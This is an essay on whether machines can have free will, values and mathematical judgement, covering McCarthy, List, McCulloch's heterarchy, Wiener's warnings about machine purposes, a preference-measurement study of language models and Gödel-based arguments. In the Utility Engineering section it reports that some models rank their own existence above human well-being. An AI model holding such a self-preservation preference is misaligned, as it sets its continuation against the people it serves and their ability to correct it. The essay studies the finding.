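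MacKay explained why a determinist still has to deliberate. A determinist choosing what to have for breakfast can't just look up what she will choose, because until she decides there may be no answer she could rely on.

### "I can, but I won't"

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wanted robots that could deliberate. McCarthy (2000) points out that a program that decides by reasoning needs information about what it can do before it has computed what it will do. He took the phrase "I can, but I won't" from his four-year-old daughter and tried to explain what it means in a deterministic world.

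His method, first published with Patrick Hayes in 1969, treats the world as a set of simple machines, or automata, that send one another signals. To find out what one automaton can bring about, we imagine cutting its output lines and setting the signals on them ourselves. The automaton can bring about an outcome if some sequence of those signals would lead to it.

McCarthy works this out for three automata that each hold a number and start at 0. The second one changes by the rule

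$$a_2(t+1) = a_2(t) + s_1(t) + 2\,s_3(t)$$

where s₁ and s₃ are the signals from the first and the third. The first sends a 2 at the start and a 1 at every later step. The third always sends 0. The second therefore runs through 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and is never at 1.

If we cut the line from the first automaton and send a 1 to the second at the start, the second goes to 1. So the first can put the second at 1, but won't. If we cut the line from the third automaton instead, the first still sends its 2, so the second jumps to 2 or more and never comes back down. The third can't put the second at 1, whatever it sends. The system is deterministic, yet "can but won't" and "can't" describe different facts about it.

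What a person can do depends on where we make the cut. If we cut at the joints, a man can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would take him over. A cut between the nerves and the muscles rules that out, but still implies that he can ride a unicycle, whether or not he has ever learned. To say that he can't dial the President's secret number because he doesn't know it, we have to cut further in, at whatever part of him makes decisions. Even that cut doesn't explain "I can't leave without saying goodbye, because it would hurt the child's feelings." McCarthy thinks that all these senses of "can" are useful and that nobody should look for a single best one. Schrödinger's dinner guest could trample the glasses in every sense except the narrowest, in which people can do only what they actually do.

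By this definition, what an automaton can do depends on its position, not on what is inside it. A traffic light stuck on red can let the cars through, because a green signal from the same post would do so. This is far too broad for an account of free will. McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, therefore also requires that the system internally work out the consequences of several actions, compare them and do the one whose result it prefers. A chess program does this, but a program that looks up each move in a table doesn't, even if it plays the same moves. Such tables exist for endgames with five or fewer pieces.

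McCarthy doubted that a frog compares consequences before it strikes at a fly, and he suggested an experiment to find out whether apes do. An ape works a lever that pushes a treat off a shelf to the left or the right. Six movable baffles, which have 64 possible settings, then deflect the treat to the ape or to its rival. If an ape that has practised on 32 of the settings gets the other 32 right without more practice, it is probably working out where the treat will go.

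An incompatibilist will object that McCarthy is no longer talking about free choice. Starting from 0 and following its rule, the first automaton always sends a 2. The line carries a 1 only after somebody has cut it and put the 1 there, and then the signal doesn't come from the automaton. The chess program may compare forty moves, but given its code and the position, only one of them could happen. On this view, a free choice requires that more than one move could follow from exactly the same conditions, and neither system meets that requirement.

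McCarthy thinks adding quantum chance or chaos would make no difference, and the dilemma gives him good reason to think so. East Germany denied its citizens choices but, as McCarthy remarks, it never denied them the kind of freedom that people look for in quantum mechanics. An incompatibilist can accept this and still hold that having choices in this sense is not enough for free will.

### Three conditions for a free machine

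In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) tries to reconcile open alternatives with deterministic hardware. He argues that a free agent must pursue goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires, have more than one course of action open to it, and have intentions that make the difference to what it does, in the sense he and Menzies used against Kim. A competent adult signing a contract meets all three conditions, but a sleepwalker does not. For a machine, List asks whether we have good reasons to explain its behaviour in these terms.

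He argues that the first condition implies the second. A political scientist who explains a vote by the voter's preferences assumes that the voter chose among several parties. Similarly, someone who asks why a self-driving car drove through a junction instead of stopping treats both as options for the car.

In a survey that List cites, almost 60% of professional philosophers called themselves compatibilists. Many compatibilists don't think freedom requires alternatives, but List does, so he has to explain how a deterministic machine can have them. Suppose a machine has four hardware states, and state 1 always leads to state 3 and state 2 always leads to state 4. Someone who describes the machine as an agent calls both 1 and 2 "undecided", 3 "goes left" and 4 "goes right". The hardware state determines what happens next, but in the description of the agent, "undecided" is sometimes followed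 by left and sometimes by right. The same system can therefore be deterministic at one level and indeterministic at another. List holds that the higher level is the one that matters for choice, because we find agents only at that level.

The mathematics is right, but Coghill argues that the theory fails because these alternatives conflict with the higher level's dependence on the lower. Whenever the machine is undecided, it is in either state 1 or state 2, and from state 1 it can't go right. A tossed coin also has two possible outcomes if we leave out the details of the toss. List's other two conditions exclude the coin, so his theory has to rely mostly on them. Hobart's objection also returns, because if nothing in the description of the agent settles whether it goes left or right, the outcome looks like luck at that level.

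List says free choices can be predictable. His friends know he will order a non-alcoholic drink, but he could still order wine. When Martin Luther refused to withdraw his criticism of the Church and supposedly said he could do no other, he meant that he couldn't withdraw it without giving up his values. That is a sensible use of "could", and close to McCarthy's. But an incompatibilist would ask whether Luther could have given up his values with everything about him as it was.

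McCarthy thinks an ordinary chess program has a little free will because it compares moves. List thinks that neither it nor a thermostat has any, since we can explain both just as well without mentioning choices. He would grant free will to a system too complex to explain in practice without mentioning choices. This seems to make a machine's freedom depend on how clever its investigators are, but List answers that a good explanation is only evidence of a capacity, as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. So if engineers one day explained a language model entirely by its circuits, the model wouldn't change, but we would lose the main reason for calling it free. If neuroscience went far enough, we could lose that reason for calling people free too.

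### Agents built from language models

List doesn't claim that any existing system meets his three conditions, but Frank Martela argued in 2025 that some do. One of Martela's examples is Voyager, a program in which a language model plays the building game Minecraft. It sets itself tasks, writes short programs to carry them out and revises them when they fail. He argues that nobody can make sense of its behaviour without assuming goals, alternatives and intentions, and concludes that it has "functional free will". He distinguishes this from "physical free will", in which intentions would alter the physical chain of causes. List rejects the distinction because it makes the functional kind sound second-rate, and he thinks free will isn't a physical property.

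Neither of them relies on randomness, although language models usually use it. A model usually computes a probability for each possible next word and draws one at random. Suppose an agent booking a ticket gives the fast train a probability of 90% and the slow train 10%. With the same instructions and timetable, it will book the slow train about one time in ten. Engineers can remove the randomness by making the model always choose the most likely word, so that the agent always books the fast train, but it would be strange to say that this takes away its freedom.

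Critics have said more about the first condition. Emily Bender and colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots", which string words together based on statistics. A model may also give different users contradictory answers, which makes it hard to say what it believes. List replies with an argument by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that a system trained only to predict words might well develop beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. He also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual neurons in language models that reliably encode places and dates. This is good evidence that the models have something like a map of the world, but it isn't evidence of desires, which intentional agency also requires.

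Sven Nyholm argues that a machine that acts only when people start and supervise it is part of a collaboration and doesn't act on its own. List compares such a machine to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for a time, and imagines a military drone that watches a coast for months and deals with threats that nobody listed in advance. This answers the objection that the machine waits for a prompt, but not the objection that somebody else chose its task. Voyager, for example, picks its own next step, but its makers told it to discover as many different things as possible. Keith Farnsworth applies a more demanding test and denies free will to present robots because they aren't wholes in Kant's sense, whose parts produce one another. Anyone who accepts this reason already agrees with Jonas about whether a machine's purposes are its own.

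### Choosing, feeling and deserving blame

List treats consciousness as unnecessary for free will, since a being that behaved exactly as we do but had no experiences could meet all three conditions. He also treats it as insufficient, because a being that only watched its experiences and controlled nothing would meet none. Some philosophers think that nothing can have real beliefs or desires without being conscious. If they are right, an unconscious machine fails the first condition. McCarthy separates having choices from knowing that one has them. His chess program has only the first, but he thinks that useful robots will need both.

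Moral responsibility requires more than free will. List thinks that great apes probably have free will but can't bear moral responsibility, because they largely lack the capacity for moral thought. McCarthy also leaves praise and blame out of his theory. But he notes that an old legal test of insanity, whether the accused could understand the nature and consequences of the act, involves nearly the same ability as his account of free will.

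Dennett held that the kinds of free will worth wanting are the ones that support responsibility. By that standard, a critic can accept almost everything List and Martela say about machines and remain unconvinced that machines have free will worth wanting. Derk Pereboom, who denies that people have the control free will requires, could agree that Voyager compares options and acts on its intentions. He would add that people do the same, and that doing so doesn't make anyone deserve punishment.

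## Can values be built into a machine or measured in it?

A chess program that compares forty moves needs a standard to compare them by, and so does a person comparing two careers. One can ask of any such standard what the system prefers, why, and whether it ought to. A smoker's behaviour shows that she prefers a cigarette to a walk, and nicotine largely explains why, but neither fact establishes whether she ought to smoke it.

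### Three circuits in a ring

In *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets* (1945), McCulloch argued that someone with consistent preferences may be unable to rank everything they value on a single scale, contrary to what economists and philosophers have often assumed. He started from observable behavior and treated choice as doing one of two acts that exclude each other. Each act therefore needs its own closed circuit, and one circuit must be able to shut the other off. McCulloch and Pitts gave the example of swallowing and breathing in, since an animal that did both at once would die.

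Suppose there are three such circuits, and A inhibits B and B inhibits C. If A also inhibits C, the animal has a hierarchy with A at the top. If C inhibits A instead, the animal chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. McCulloch called this a heterarchy, and six neurons are enough to build one. Arbib points out in *A Note on a Heterarchy of Values* that dictionaries define the word as rule by an alien, but McCulloch's sense caught on among cyberneticians.

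No scale can represent the ring. If u(X) is the number that measures how much the animal values X, its choices require

$$u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)$$

so u(A) would have to be greater than itself. McCulloch concluded that such an animal has no highest good. He thought its choices only looked inconsistent and in fact showed "consistency of a higher order".

The network proves that a nervous system could have circular preferences, but not that any animal does. McCulloch added that nobody could predict the behavior of an animal with such a network from a theory based on a scale of values. That is true, but a three-line table listing the preferred act in each pair would predict all its choices between two acts.

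His paper doesn't cover what happens when something calls for all three acts at once. If A is active, it shuts off B. With B off, nothing holds back C, and C shuts off A, so no steady pattern satisfies all three connections, whereas a hierarchy would settle on A. Suppose each circuit is on at one step exactly when its inhibitor was off at the step before. Starting with A alone, the net goes to A and C, then C alone, then B and C, then B alone, then A and B, and then back to A alone. Engineers build oscillators from three inverters in the same way. In half of these steps the animal would attempt two incompatible acts, which the inhibition was supposed to prevent.

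### Rats and rectangles

McCulloch thought he had seen such circular preferences in real animals. McCulloch and Pitts report that rats starved until almost all of them prefer food to sex also prefer sex to avoiding pain, and avoiding pain to food. In his 1952 paper, McCulloch describes the animals as "say, a hundred male rats". Neither paper names an experiment. The 1945 paper mentions circular preferences in aesthetics, economics and the study of conditioned reflexes, but its only reference is to McCulloch and Pitts's own work.

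If the report were accurate, it would be strong evidence. A group can have circular preferences when none of its members does. In McCulloch's example, three people, A, B and C, hold an election in which each ranks himself first, the neighbour on his right second and the one on his left last. A then beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A. But any one voter's ranking can agree with at most two of those three results. So if more than two-thirds of the rats made each of the three choices, some individual rats must have had circular preferences. If 95% made each choice, at least 85% must have.

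The experiments on the separate choices don't support him. Warden (1931), in *Animal Motivation*, counted how often rats would cross an electrified grid in 20 minutes to reach something they lacked. Males crossed an average of 19.1 times for food after four days without it. Their highest average for a female was 13.5, after one day's separation. These figures show that hungry rats will accept at least a mild shock to get food. McCulloch and Pitts had said that rats equally drawn to food and sex would take far more punishment for sex. Warden's figures don't refute that, because he measured each drive by itself and at its peak.

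Sachs and Marsan (1972), in *Male rats prefer sex to food after 6 days of food deprivation*, tested the remaining choice by offering male rats food and a receptive female at the same moment. Of the 24 rats they had deprived of food for one to six days, only five ate before mating, and they ate briefly. Two others ate and didn't mate. Rats in an older maze experiment went to the food on 62% of trials, but Sachs and Marsan thought its controls were too weak to interpret the result. A longer fast might reverse the preference. McCulloch's report is an anecdote unless one experiment shows the same rats making all three choices under the same conditions.

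McCulloch's experiment with rectangles is better evidence, because he tested people's preferences himself. He recalls in *Recollections of the Many Sources of Cybernetics* that he wrote his 1923 master's thesis on the shapes people find beautiful. He showed people white outlines on black cards and asked which of two they liked better. In *Machines That Think and Want*, he says that with three very similar rectangles, people consistently preferred the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. This held for individuals as well as on average. He threw the data away as inconsistent and only later decided that they meant something.

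The psychologist Amos Tversky published a better-documented case in 1969. He offered people a series of gambles in which each prize was 25 cents smaller than the one before and the chance of winning rose by 1/24. Some people chose the bigger prize whenever they compared neighbouring gambles, because the odds looked about the same. But they preferred the last gamble to the first, because that difference in odds was too big to ignore. On this account, a habit of ignoring small differences can produce a circle of preferences without any special wiring. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues disputed even these results in 2011, arguing that most such data fit people who have an ordinary ranking at any moment but change it from one trial to the next.

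### Is a circle a mistake?

Suppose a collector has McCulloch's circular taste and owns picture C. She prefers B, so she pays a penny to swap C for B. She pays another penny to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. She now has the picture she started with and is three pence poorer. Donald Davidson and two colleagues published this argument in 1955, and philosophers call it the money pump.

The usual reply is that if she knows the three offers in advance, she can reason backwards. Once she had A, she would pay for C, so accepting A means ending up with C. She prefers B, which she would already have, so she buys B for a penny and stops there, a good bargain by her own standards.

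This works only if the seller gives up when she refuses. In 2000 Wlodek Rabinowicz described a persistent seller who can exploit even a buyer who looks ahead. Suppose he will make three offers whatever she does, each time offering the picture she prefers to the one she has. She will accept the last offer. If she refused the second, she would end up one place further back on the circle. She always prefers the picture one place further on, so she accepts the second offer too, and the first for the same reason. She ends up with C and three pence poorer, even though she foresaw all of this.

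She could escape by deciding never to buy back anything she has given up. But then her choices would depend on her history as well as on the two pictures in front of her, and her circular taste would no longer determine what she does.

A rat can't be exploited for money. Its wants also change as it eats, so it can sensibly go from food to a mate to shelter and back to food. But McCulloch's circle requires the preferences to be circular while conditions stay the same. Such a circle looks more like a defect than a higher order of value, because it leaves an animal undecided when all three ends are within reach and leaves a trader open to exploitation.

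McCulloch's claim that values have no common measure doesn't depend on circular preferences. Someone may be unable to rank a friendship against a salary. Because she prefers neither, no seller can count on her paying to swap one for the other.

### Machines that learn the rules from their opponents

In 1952 McCulloch considered how a machine might acquire standards of conduct. He imagined up to a hundred machines that call one another to play chess. Each has one feedback circuit that makes it want to play and another that makes it want to win.

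McCulloch calls a game-playing machine ethical if it starts without the rules. Its opponent stops playing whenever the machine makes an illegal move, and the machine works out the rules from many such interruptions. A moral machine has the rules in its program, like a person with a revealed religion. A virtuous machine has parts that can't make an illegal move. McCulloch thought all three might play equally well.

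McCulloch's ethical machine can also learn Go, draughts or any other game that its society plays, but it has problems that the other machines don't. In chess, it will infer that nobody may move two pieces at once, until an opponent castles. It can never be certain of the rules, because the next game may contradict what it has learned. If its opponents cheat in a consistent way, it will learn the cheating as a rule.

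McCulloch says that the ethical machine is free because its makers neither told it what it ought to do nor made it incapable of misbehaving. But they did give it its desires. He admits that he assumed one desire too many, since a machine that only wants to play will learn to win if its opponents also quit when it makes too many losing moves. The machine learns from an opponent's departure only because it wants the game to go on. By giving it that desire, its makers decided what it would experience as a penalty, even though they didn't tell it the rules.

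The machine also can't distinguish a rule from a whim. If its opponents were bad losers who left whenever it took a queen, it would learn that taking queens is illegal, just as it learns that rooks don't move diagonally.

Fixed desires don't by themselves rule out freedom, since natural selection gave people theirs. McCulloch thought people were a mixture: virtuous in the reflexes that keep them alive, moral in what their families instil, and ethical only as far as life in a changing society has educated them. But a human chess player can come to think that chess is ruining her life, and give it up. McCulloch's machine is free to discover how to satisfy its desire to play, but it has nothing with which to judge that desire.

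McCulloch proposed a science that observes what organisms and machines choose and looks for the causes. He didn't claim to have explained goodness, and told his audience that "on questions of good and evil, science has nothing to say". By "ethical" he meant conduct that develops in a group and serves the ends the group creates, so the code of a gang of thieves would count as ethical. He also conceded that a machine may treat others as having goals only in order to use them. That falls short of Kant's demand that we never treat people merely as means, but McCulloch hoped it might support an ethic of enlightened selfishness.

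### The purpose put into the machine

Wiener worried about machines whose owners, unlike the opponents of McCulloch's machines, wouldn't know in time when to quit. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), he argued against the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main example was a draughts program developed at IBM. It reviewed past games, adjusted the weight it gave to factors such as captured pieces and mobility, and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play.

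In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener similarly says that a system learns if it changes how it turns incoming messages into outgoing ones so as to do better by some criterion of merit. In draughts the criterion is winning, which nobody is likely to regret choosing, but outside games it's easy to choose a criterion that one will regret.

To show how, Wiener told W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", which he used again in *God and Golem, Inc.* A man gets a talisman that grants three wishes, and wishes for £200. Soon an official from his son's factory comes to tell him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. The man wishes for his son to come back, and a ghost knocks at the door. He uses his last wish to send it away.

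Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. Its owner goes bankrupt from unsold stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Suppose the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day. While customers want at least that many, maximum production and maximum profit require the same behaviour, so watching the factory won't show which goal it was programmed for. If demand falls to 6,000, the unsold stock grows by 4,000 bottles a day and passes 700,000 within six months.

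The owner of a machine with an off switch also needs to know when to use it. Wiener compared an owner who doesn't know this to a patient with sound muscles who falls over because his nerves don't signal how he is standing. Wiener wrote that if a machine works too fast for anyone to correct it, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is "the purpose which we really desire".

Arthur Samuel, who had written the draughts program, replied in *Science* that September. He said that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from those by the programmer's rules. He argued that anyone who believes a machine could develop a will of its own must either believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion and that people are as mechanical as machines.

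This doesn't answer Wiener's warning, because the monkey's paw can do harm without a will. The bottle factory would carry out human intentions, as Samuel says, and still ruin its owner. Wiener and Samuel disagree more directly about where a machine's purposes come from. McCulloch had already rejected Samuel's choice between magic and illusion, because he regarded people as the latest in a long line of evolving robots and still thought they had wants.

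*Machine wanting* (2013) supports Samuel in a different way. It argues that wants are physical things or events, not propositions, so a want can't be the conclusion of a purely logical argument, and no machine that runs on pure logic will ever want anything. But a computer is physical too, and whether its states can amount to wants depends on what those states do, which the argument about logic doesn't settle.

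### Five hundred imaginary outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure what language models prefer. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, answering only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

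There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked about a selection and fitted a formula that gives each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns the gap between two outcomes into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose the better outcome 76% of the time. A good fit would be evidence against McCulloch's ring, because no values of μ and σ can make all three of its preferences more likely than not.

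The larger models had less circular preferences. If a model chose at random between the options in each pair, a quarter of all triples would be circular, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are. In the largest models, less than 1% were. Larger models were also more decisive, and more consistent when the researchers reworded the comparison. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems and aren't just parroting opinions. They also report that some models have alarming preferences, including placing their own existence above human well-being, although their developers had trained them to behave acceptably.

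The numbers are good evidence that the answers form an order. It's less clear that the order reflects the model's own preferences. Most people would rather lose a wallet than a leg, and a model that predicts human writing well will have learned such rankings. Larger models may therefore give fewer circular answers because they know more about what people prefer. The method also relies mainly on stated preferences. McCulloch thought a science of value had to observe an overt act, and typing "A" in answer to a hypothetical question hardly qualifies.

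The format of the question matters too. If a model always picks the first option, it will choose each option equally often when the order is swapped, and the method will record it as indifferent when it's only responding to the layout. The format also gives a model no way to decline to choose. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in 2025 that the cultural preferences of leading models changed a good deal with how the question was presented. A model's preferences on some cultural questions were also a poor guide to its preferences on others, and instructions to adopt a particular culture's outlook had erratic effects. These findings concern different questions from those in *Utility Engineering*, so both could be right. A model may rank a broken leg below a parrot however the question is presented, but give inconsistent answers about the duties of children to their parents.

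Only a weak form of Samuel's claim is consistent with this evidence. Engineers choose a model's training procedure and data, so one can still say that its preferences derive from rules they laid down. But if "derive" covers preferences that nobody intended and that developers tried to prevent, the claim no longer implies that a machine carries out human intentions. Wiener was right on that point. Samuel could still say that the models have no will, since ranking imaginary outcomes doesn't show that a model wants any of them.

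### Values written down in advance

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company's models should behave, shows how a designer might try to give a machine the right values. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness, which means that a model should serve what people value, within limits OpenAI sets, and should ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest sign of what they value.

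That wording fits Wiener's example of the talisman that grants a man's wish for £200 by killing his son. The man also values his son, so a talisman that took his words only as evidence of what he valued wouldn't have killed the son to get the money. In McCulloch's terms the models are moral machines, because their makers supply the principles. But McCulloch's moral machine only has to follow rules. OpenAI's reason for the change is that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and it is exploring ways to teach them why the principles matter.

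The document states what OpenAI wants its models to value. Someone has to test a model to find out whether it has those values, and neither the document nor the test can show that they are the right ones.

### Consistent either way

Reversing the sign of every μ in the formula reverses every preference, so the model would prefer the broken leg to the parrot. Its preferences would contain as many circles as before, and the formula would fit its answers equally well. Coherence therefore can't be used to tell a good set of values from its opposite.

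David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morals move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. John Stuart Mill tried to explain it in 1861 by arguing that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it, much as the only proof that something is visible is that people see it. G. E. Moore replied in 1903 that "visible" means that people can see something, while "desirable" means that they ought to desire it. People can desire things that are bad for them, such as cigarettes, or bad for others.

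A more careful version of Mill's idea appeals to what people would want if they were calm and fully informed. This gives measured preferences some weight as evidence. A smoker may want a cigarette now but say, after reading about lung disease, that she wishes she didn't. Somebody still has to decide which corrections count. Correcting her mistakes about tobacco is uncontroversial, but if we also imagine her kinder than she is, we have assumed that kindness is good, which we can't establish by measuring her preferences.

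Mazeika and colleagues tried changing a model's values to match those of a citizens' assembly, and report that this reduced its political bias. Asking citizens may well be fairer than leaving the values to the training data, but that is a judgement about who should decide. McCulloch's election also shows that the citizens may not have a single ranking to copy. If three of them vote as his voters do, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Someone would have to overrule one of those majorities to give the model a consistent ranking, and because the majorities are equal, the vote counts can't determine which one.

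## Does a machine that finds proofs choose them?

Mathematics is a good place to see how much a machine can select for itself, because a computer can check a proof, whereas it can't check whether a citizens' assembly ranked its values correctly. One theorem is that the odd numbers, added up from 1, always give a square, as in 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. Someone proving it has to pick a next step, perhaps by noticing that n² + (2n + 1) equals (n + 1)². She can also pick between whole proofs, because the theorem can be proved with a drawing in which each odd number forms an L-shaped border around the previous square. Somebody also thought this theorem more worth proving than 3,817 + 2,946 = 6,763, which is equally true. The algebraic proof needs the axiom of induction, under which a property holds for every positive whole number if it holds for 1 and passes from each number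 to the next. A mathematician who prefers general patterns to single sums is also applying a standard of what matters.

That makes five selections: a step, a proof, a theorem worth proving, a set of axioms and a standard of what matters. A machine could make some of them without making the others.

### Twenty bits

Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, treated intelligence as selection. He argued that ideas are easy to generate but hard to sort. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols, so if each could be any of 50 letters and signs, it is one of about 2⁷³ possible strings. Ashby calculated that if the left and right turns of colliding air molecules are read as binary digits, every cubic centimetre of air produces the equation more than 100,000 times a second. A child might doodle it too, but would doodle cos²x + sin²x = 2 just as readily. Learning mathematics leads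 the child to produce less and be more selective.

Picking one candidate proof from 2²⁰, or about a million, takes 20 bits, because each bit halves what is left. A test that only one candidate in 1,024 passes supplies 10 of them:

$$\log_2 2^{20} - \log_2 2^{10} = 20 - 10 = 10$$

About 1,024 candidates remain, and the other 10 bits needed to select one must come from another source, such as a further test or a person's judgement. If the program stops at the first candidate that passes, the search order determines which one it selects.

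Ashby used this arithmetic against the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. Suppose a man who knows two plumbers decides to call Green, a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. Ashby compared this to a stoker, whose shovelling releases far more power from the coal than his muscles could supply. The comparison is apt, but it also shows that an amplifier needs an outside source. Just as the stoker's extra power comes from the coal, the secretary's 15.6 bits come from the telephone company, which had already matched names to numbers.

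In 1952 Ashby argued that a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. According to the introduction printed with the 1956 paper, his reason was that a machine able to use information from its own experience is really designed by both its builder and the environment that taught it. Even a poor player can write the rule "keep whatever wins". Under that rule, each game supplies at most one bit if draws are ignored, so finding the best of 2²⁰ ways of playing takes at least 20 games, and in practice far more. At the end of *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby gave the biological precedent of genes, which regularly build brains that do more than the genes could have specified in detail.

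A program that looks for proofs can draw on logic and on past mathematics. The axioms determine whether a list of steps is a proof, and a checker can test this. A language model trained on mathematicians' writing tends to propose steps like those they would have tried. If the model ranks the right candidate in the top 1,024 of a million, past mathematicians have in effect supplied about 10 bits of information before the checker starts.

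Finding a proof with only a checker would be hopelessly slow. Ashby imagined a problem with a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values. Testing every combination would take 10²⁰⁰⁰ trials, but if each component could be tested separately, 100,000 trials would be enough, which would take just over a day at one per second. Proofs fall between these extremes. A checker can establish that each step is valid, but not that it helps prove the theorem, and most valid steps don't help.

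### Gödel's sentence

Some philosophers have argued that mathematicians can recognise truths that no machine could reach. They rely on the first incompleteness theorem, which Kurt Gödel published in 1931 and J. B. Rosser slightly strengthened in 1936. Rosser's version covers any system of axioms and rules that a computer could apply and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If such a system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its denial, then there is a statement about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor refute.

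Gödel assigned a number to every formula and every proof, so that claims about proofs became claims about numbers. He then constructed a sentence G that is true exactly when the system, S, has no proof of G. If S did prove G, that proof would have a number. S could then prove by arithmetic that this number encodes a proof of G, and so would also prove that G is false. So if S is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is therefore true.

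Michael Polanyi built an argument on this for a discussion at the University of Manchester on 27 October 1949. Blum (2010) published Polanyi's prepared statement in *Michael Polanyi*. Polanyi wrote that a mathematician who reflects on S can see that G is true and can add it to the axioms. The enlarged system has a new unprovable sentence, so the mathematician can repeat this without end. Polanyi concluded that nobody could formalise this procedure and that only a human mind could carry it out.

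A reader of the typescript objected in the margin, in handwriting that Blum thinks could be Turing's. The reader noted that the language in which the mathematician reflects on S can itself be formalised. Where Polanyi had written that our minds aren't limited as formal languages are, the reader wrote, "But they are. Otherwise we get into the paradoxes."

An anonymous member of the philosophy department took minutes, which Jack Copeland later edited as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, by Turing and others. The mathematician Max Newman told Polanyi that the unprovable sentences follow from a definite rule, so a machine can produce them. A program would only need to add the unprovable sentence G to the system S, work out the new system's unprovable sentence, add that, and repeat. Newman thought it more interesting to ask whether a machine could have produced Gödel's original paper, which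 would have required seeing that one can turn proofs into numbers and that this was worth doing.

Turing described a machine that, on reaching a contradiction, goes back over what led to it. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson asked whether human beings do this, and Turing replied that mathematicians do. Polanyi held that one can specify a machine completely but not a mind. Turing answered that nobody had specified the mind yet, but that this didn't show that nobody could. He added that it would be impossible to discover the program inside even quite a simple machine.

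Polanyi's statement also contains an argument that doesn't depend on Gödel. Kant had pointed out that applying a rule takes judgement, since a rule for applying the rule would itself need applying. Polanyi's example was that France and Switzerland tried to bind judges to a strict reading of the law, but systems of interpretation grew up around the codes anyway. This is good evidence that written rules leave gaps. But habit can end the regress of rules, as it does when an animal picks out what is relevant, and training can give habits to machines as well as to judges.

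### The premise Lucas needed

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing accepted that for any given machine there are questions it can't answer correctly, but he replied that nobody had proved people to be free of such limits. He added that people often get things wrong, and that finding a question that one machine gets wrong doesn't mean someone has outdone every machine at once.

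The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas gave the argument its best-known form in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), which he designed partly to withstand Turing's reply. Lucas asks the mechanist to name one machine, M, that is supposed to model Lucas's mind, rather than claiming to beat every machine at once. Whatever M can prove belongs to some formal system, so there is a Gödel sentence that M can't prove but Lucas can see is true. M therefore isn't a model of his mind, and he can repeat the argument against any other machine the mechanist names.

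Hilary Putnam had already found the gap in *Minds and Machines* (1960), which answered an earlier version of the argument. All that a mathematician can prove about M's sentence is

$$\text{if } M \text{ is consistent, then } G_M \text{ is true}$$

and M can prove that too. To get rid of the "if", Lucas has to know that M is consistent. He might know this about a few simple axioms. But a machine that reproduced everything a mathematician would ever assert would be enormously complicated, and he would have no way of knowing that it never contradicts itself. Gottlob Frege thought that his axioms for arithmetic were truths of logic, and in 1902, with the second volume of his work at the printer, Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction.

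Lucas answered that a mind must be consistent, because a contradiction in a formal system lets one prove anything, and people don't believe just anything. But people can hold two conflicting beliefs without drawing every conclusion from them, and so could the machine Turing described at Manchester. Gödel's second theorem, that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, also counts against Lucas. If Lucas were such a machine, he couldn't prove his own Gödel sentence, but he might still feel sure that he was consistent.

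The argument therefore doesn't show that people can recognise mathematical truths that machines can't, and it doesn't settle who should pick new axioms. If everything S proves about whole numbers is true, one can add either G or its denial to S without creating a contradiction.

### Questions left for us to decide

In a 1990 lecture, *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, Heinz von Foerster, the physicist who edited the proceedings of the main cybernetics conferences, drew a lesson about freedom from this: "Only those questions that are in principle undecidable, we can decide." Whether 3,396,714 is divisible by 2 is a decidable question because the rules of arithmetic already settle the answer. No such rules settle how the universe began, so von Foerster thought that we are free to choose our answer and are responsible for it.

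He concludes more from Gödel's theorem than it supports. A statement is undecidable in Gödel's sense only relative to a particular system, and a stronger system can decide it. Being undecidable also doesn't make a statement a matter of choice. Adding the denial of G to S gives a consistent system, but that system proves the false claim that G has a proof in S. The question of how the universe began isn't a sentence in a formal system, and it may have a definite answer for which the evidence is gone.

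The continuum hypothesis is a better example for von Foerster. It says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Between 1938 and 1963, Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, can neither refute nor prove it. Mathematicians can therefore assume either the hypothesis or its negation. Gödel still believed that the hypothesis was really true or false and that better axioms would settle it.

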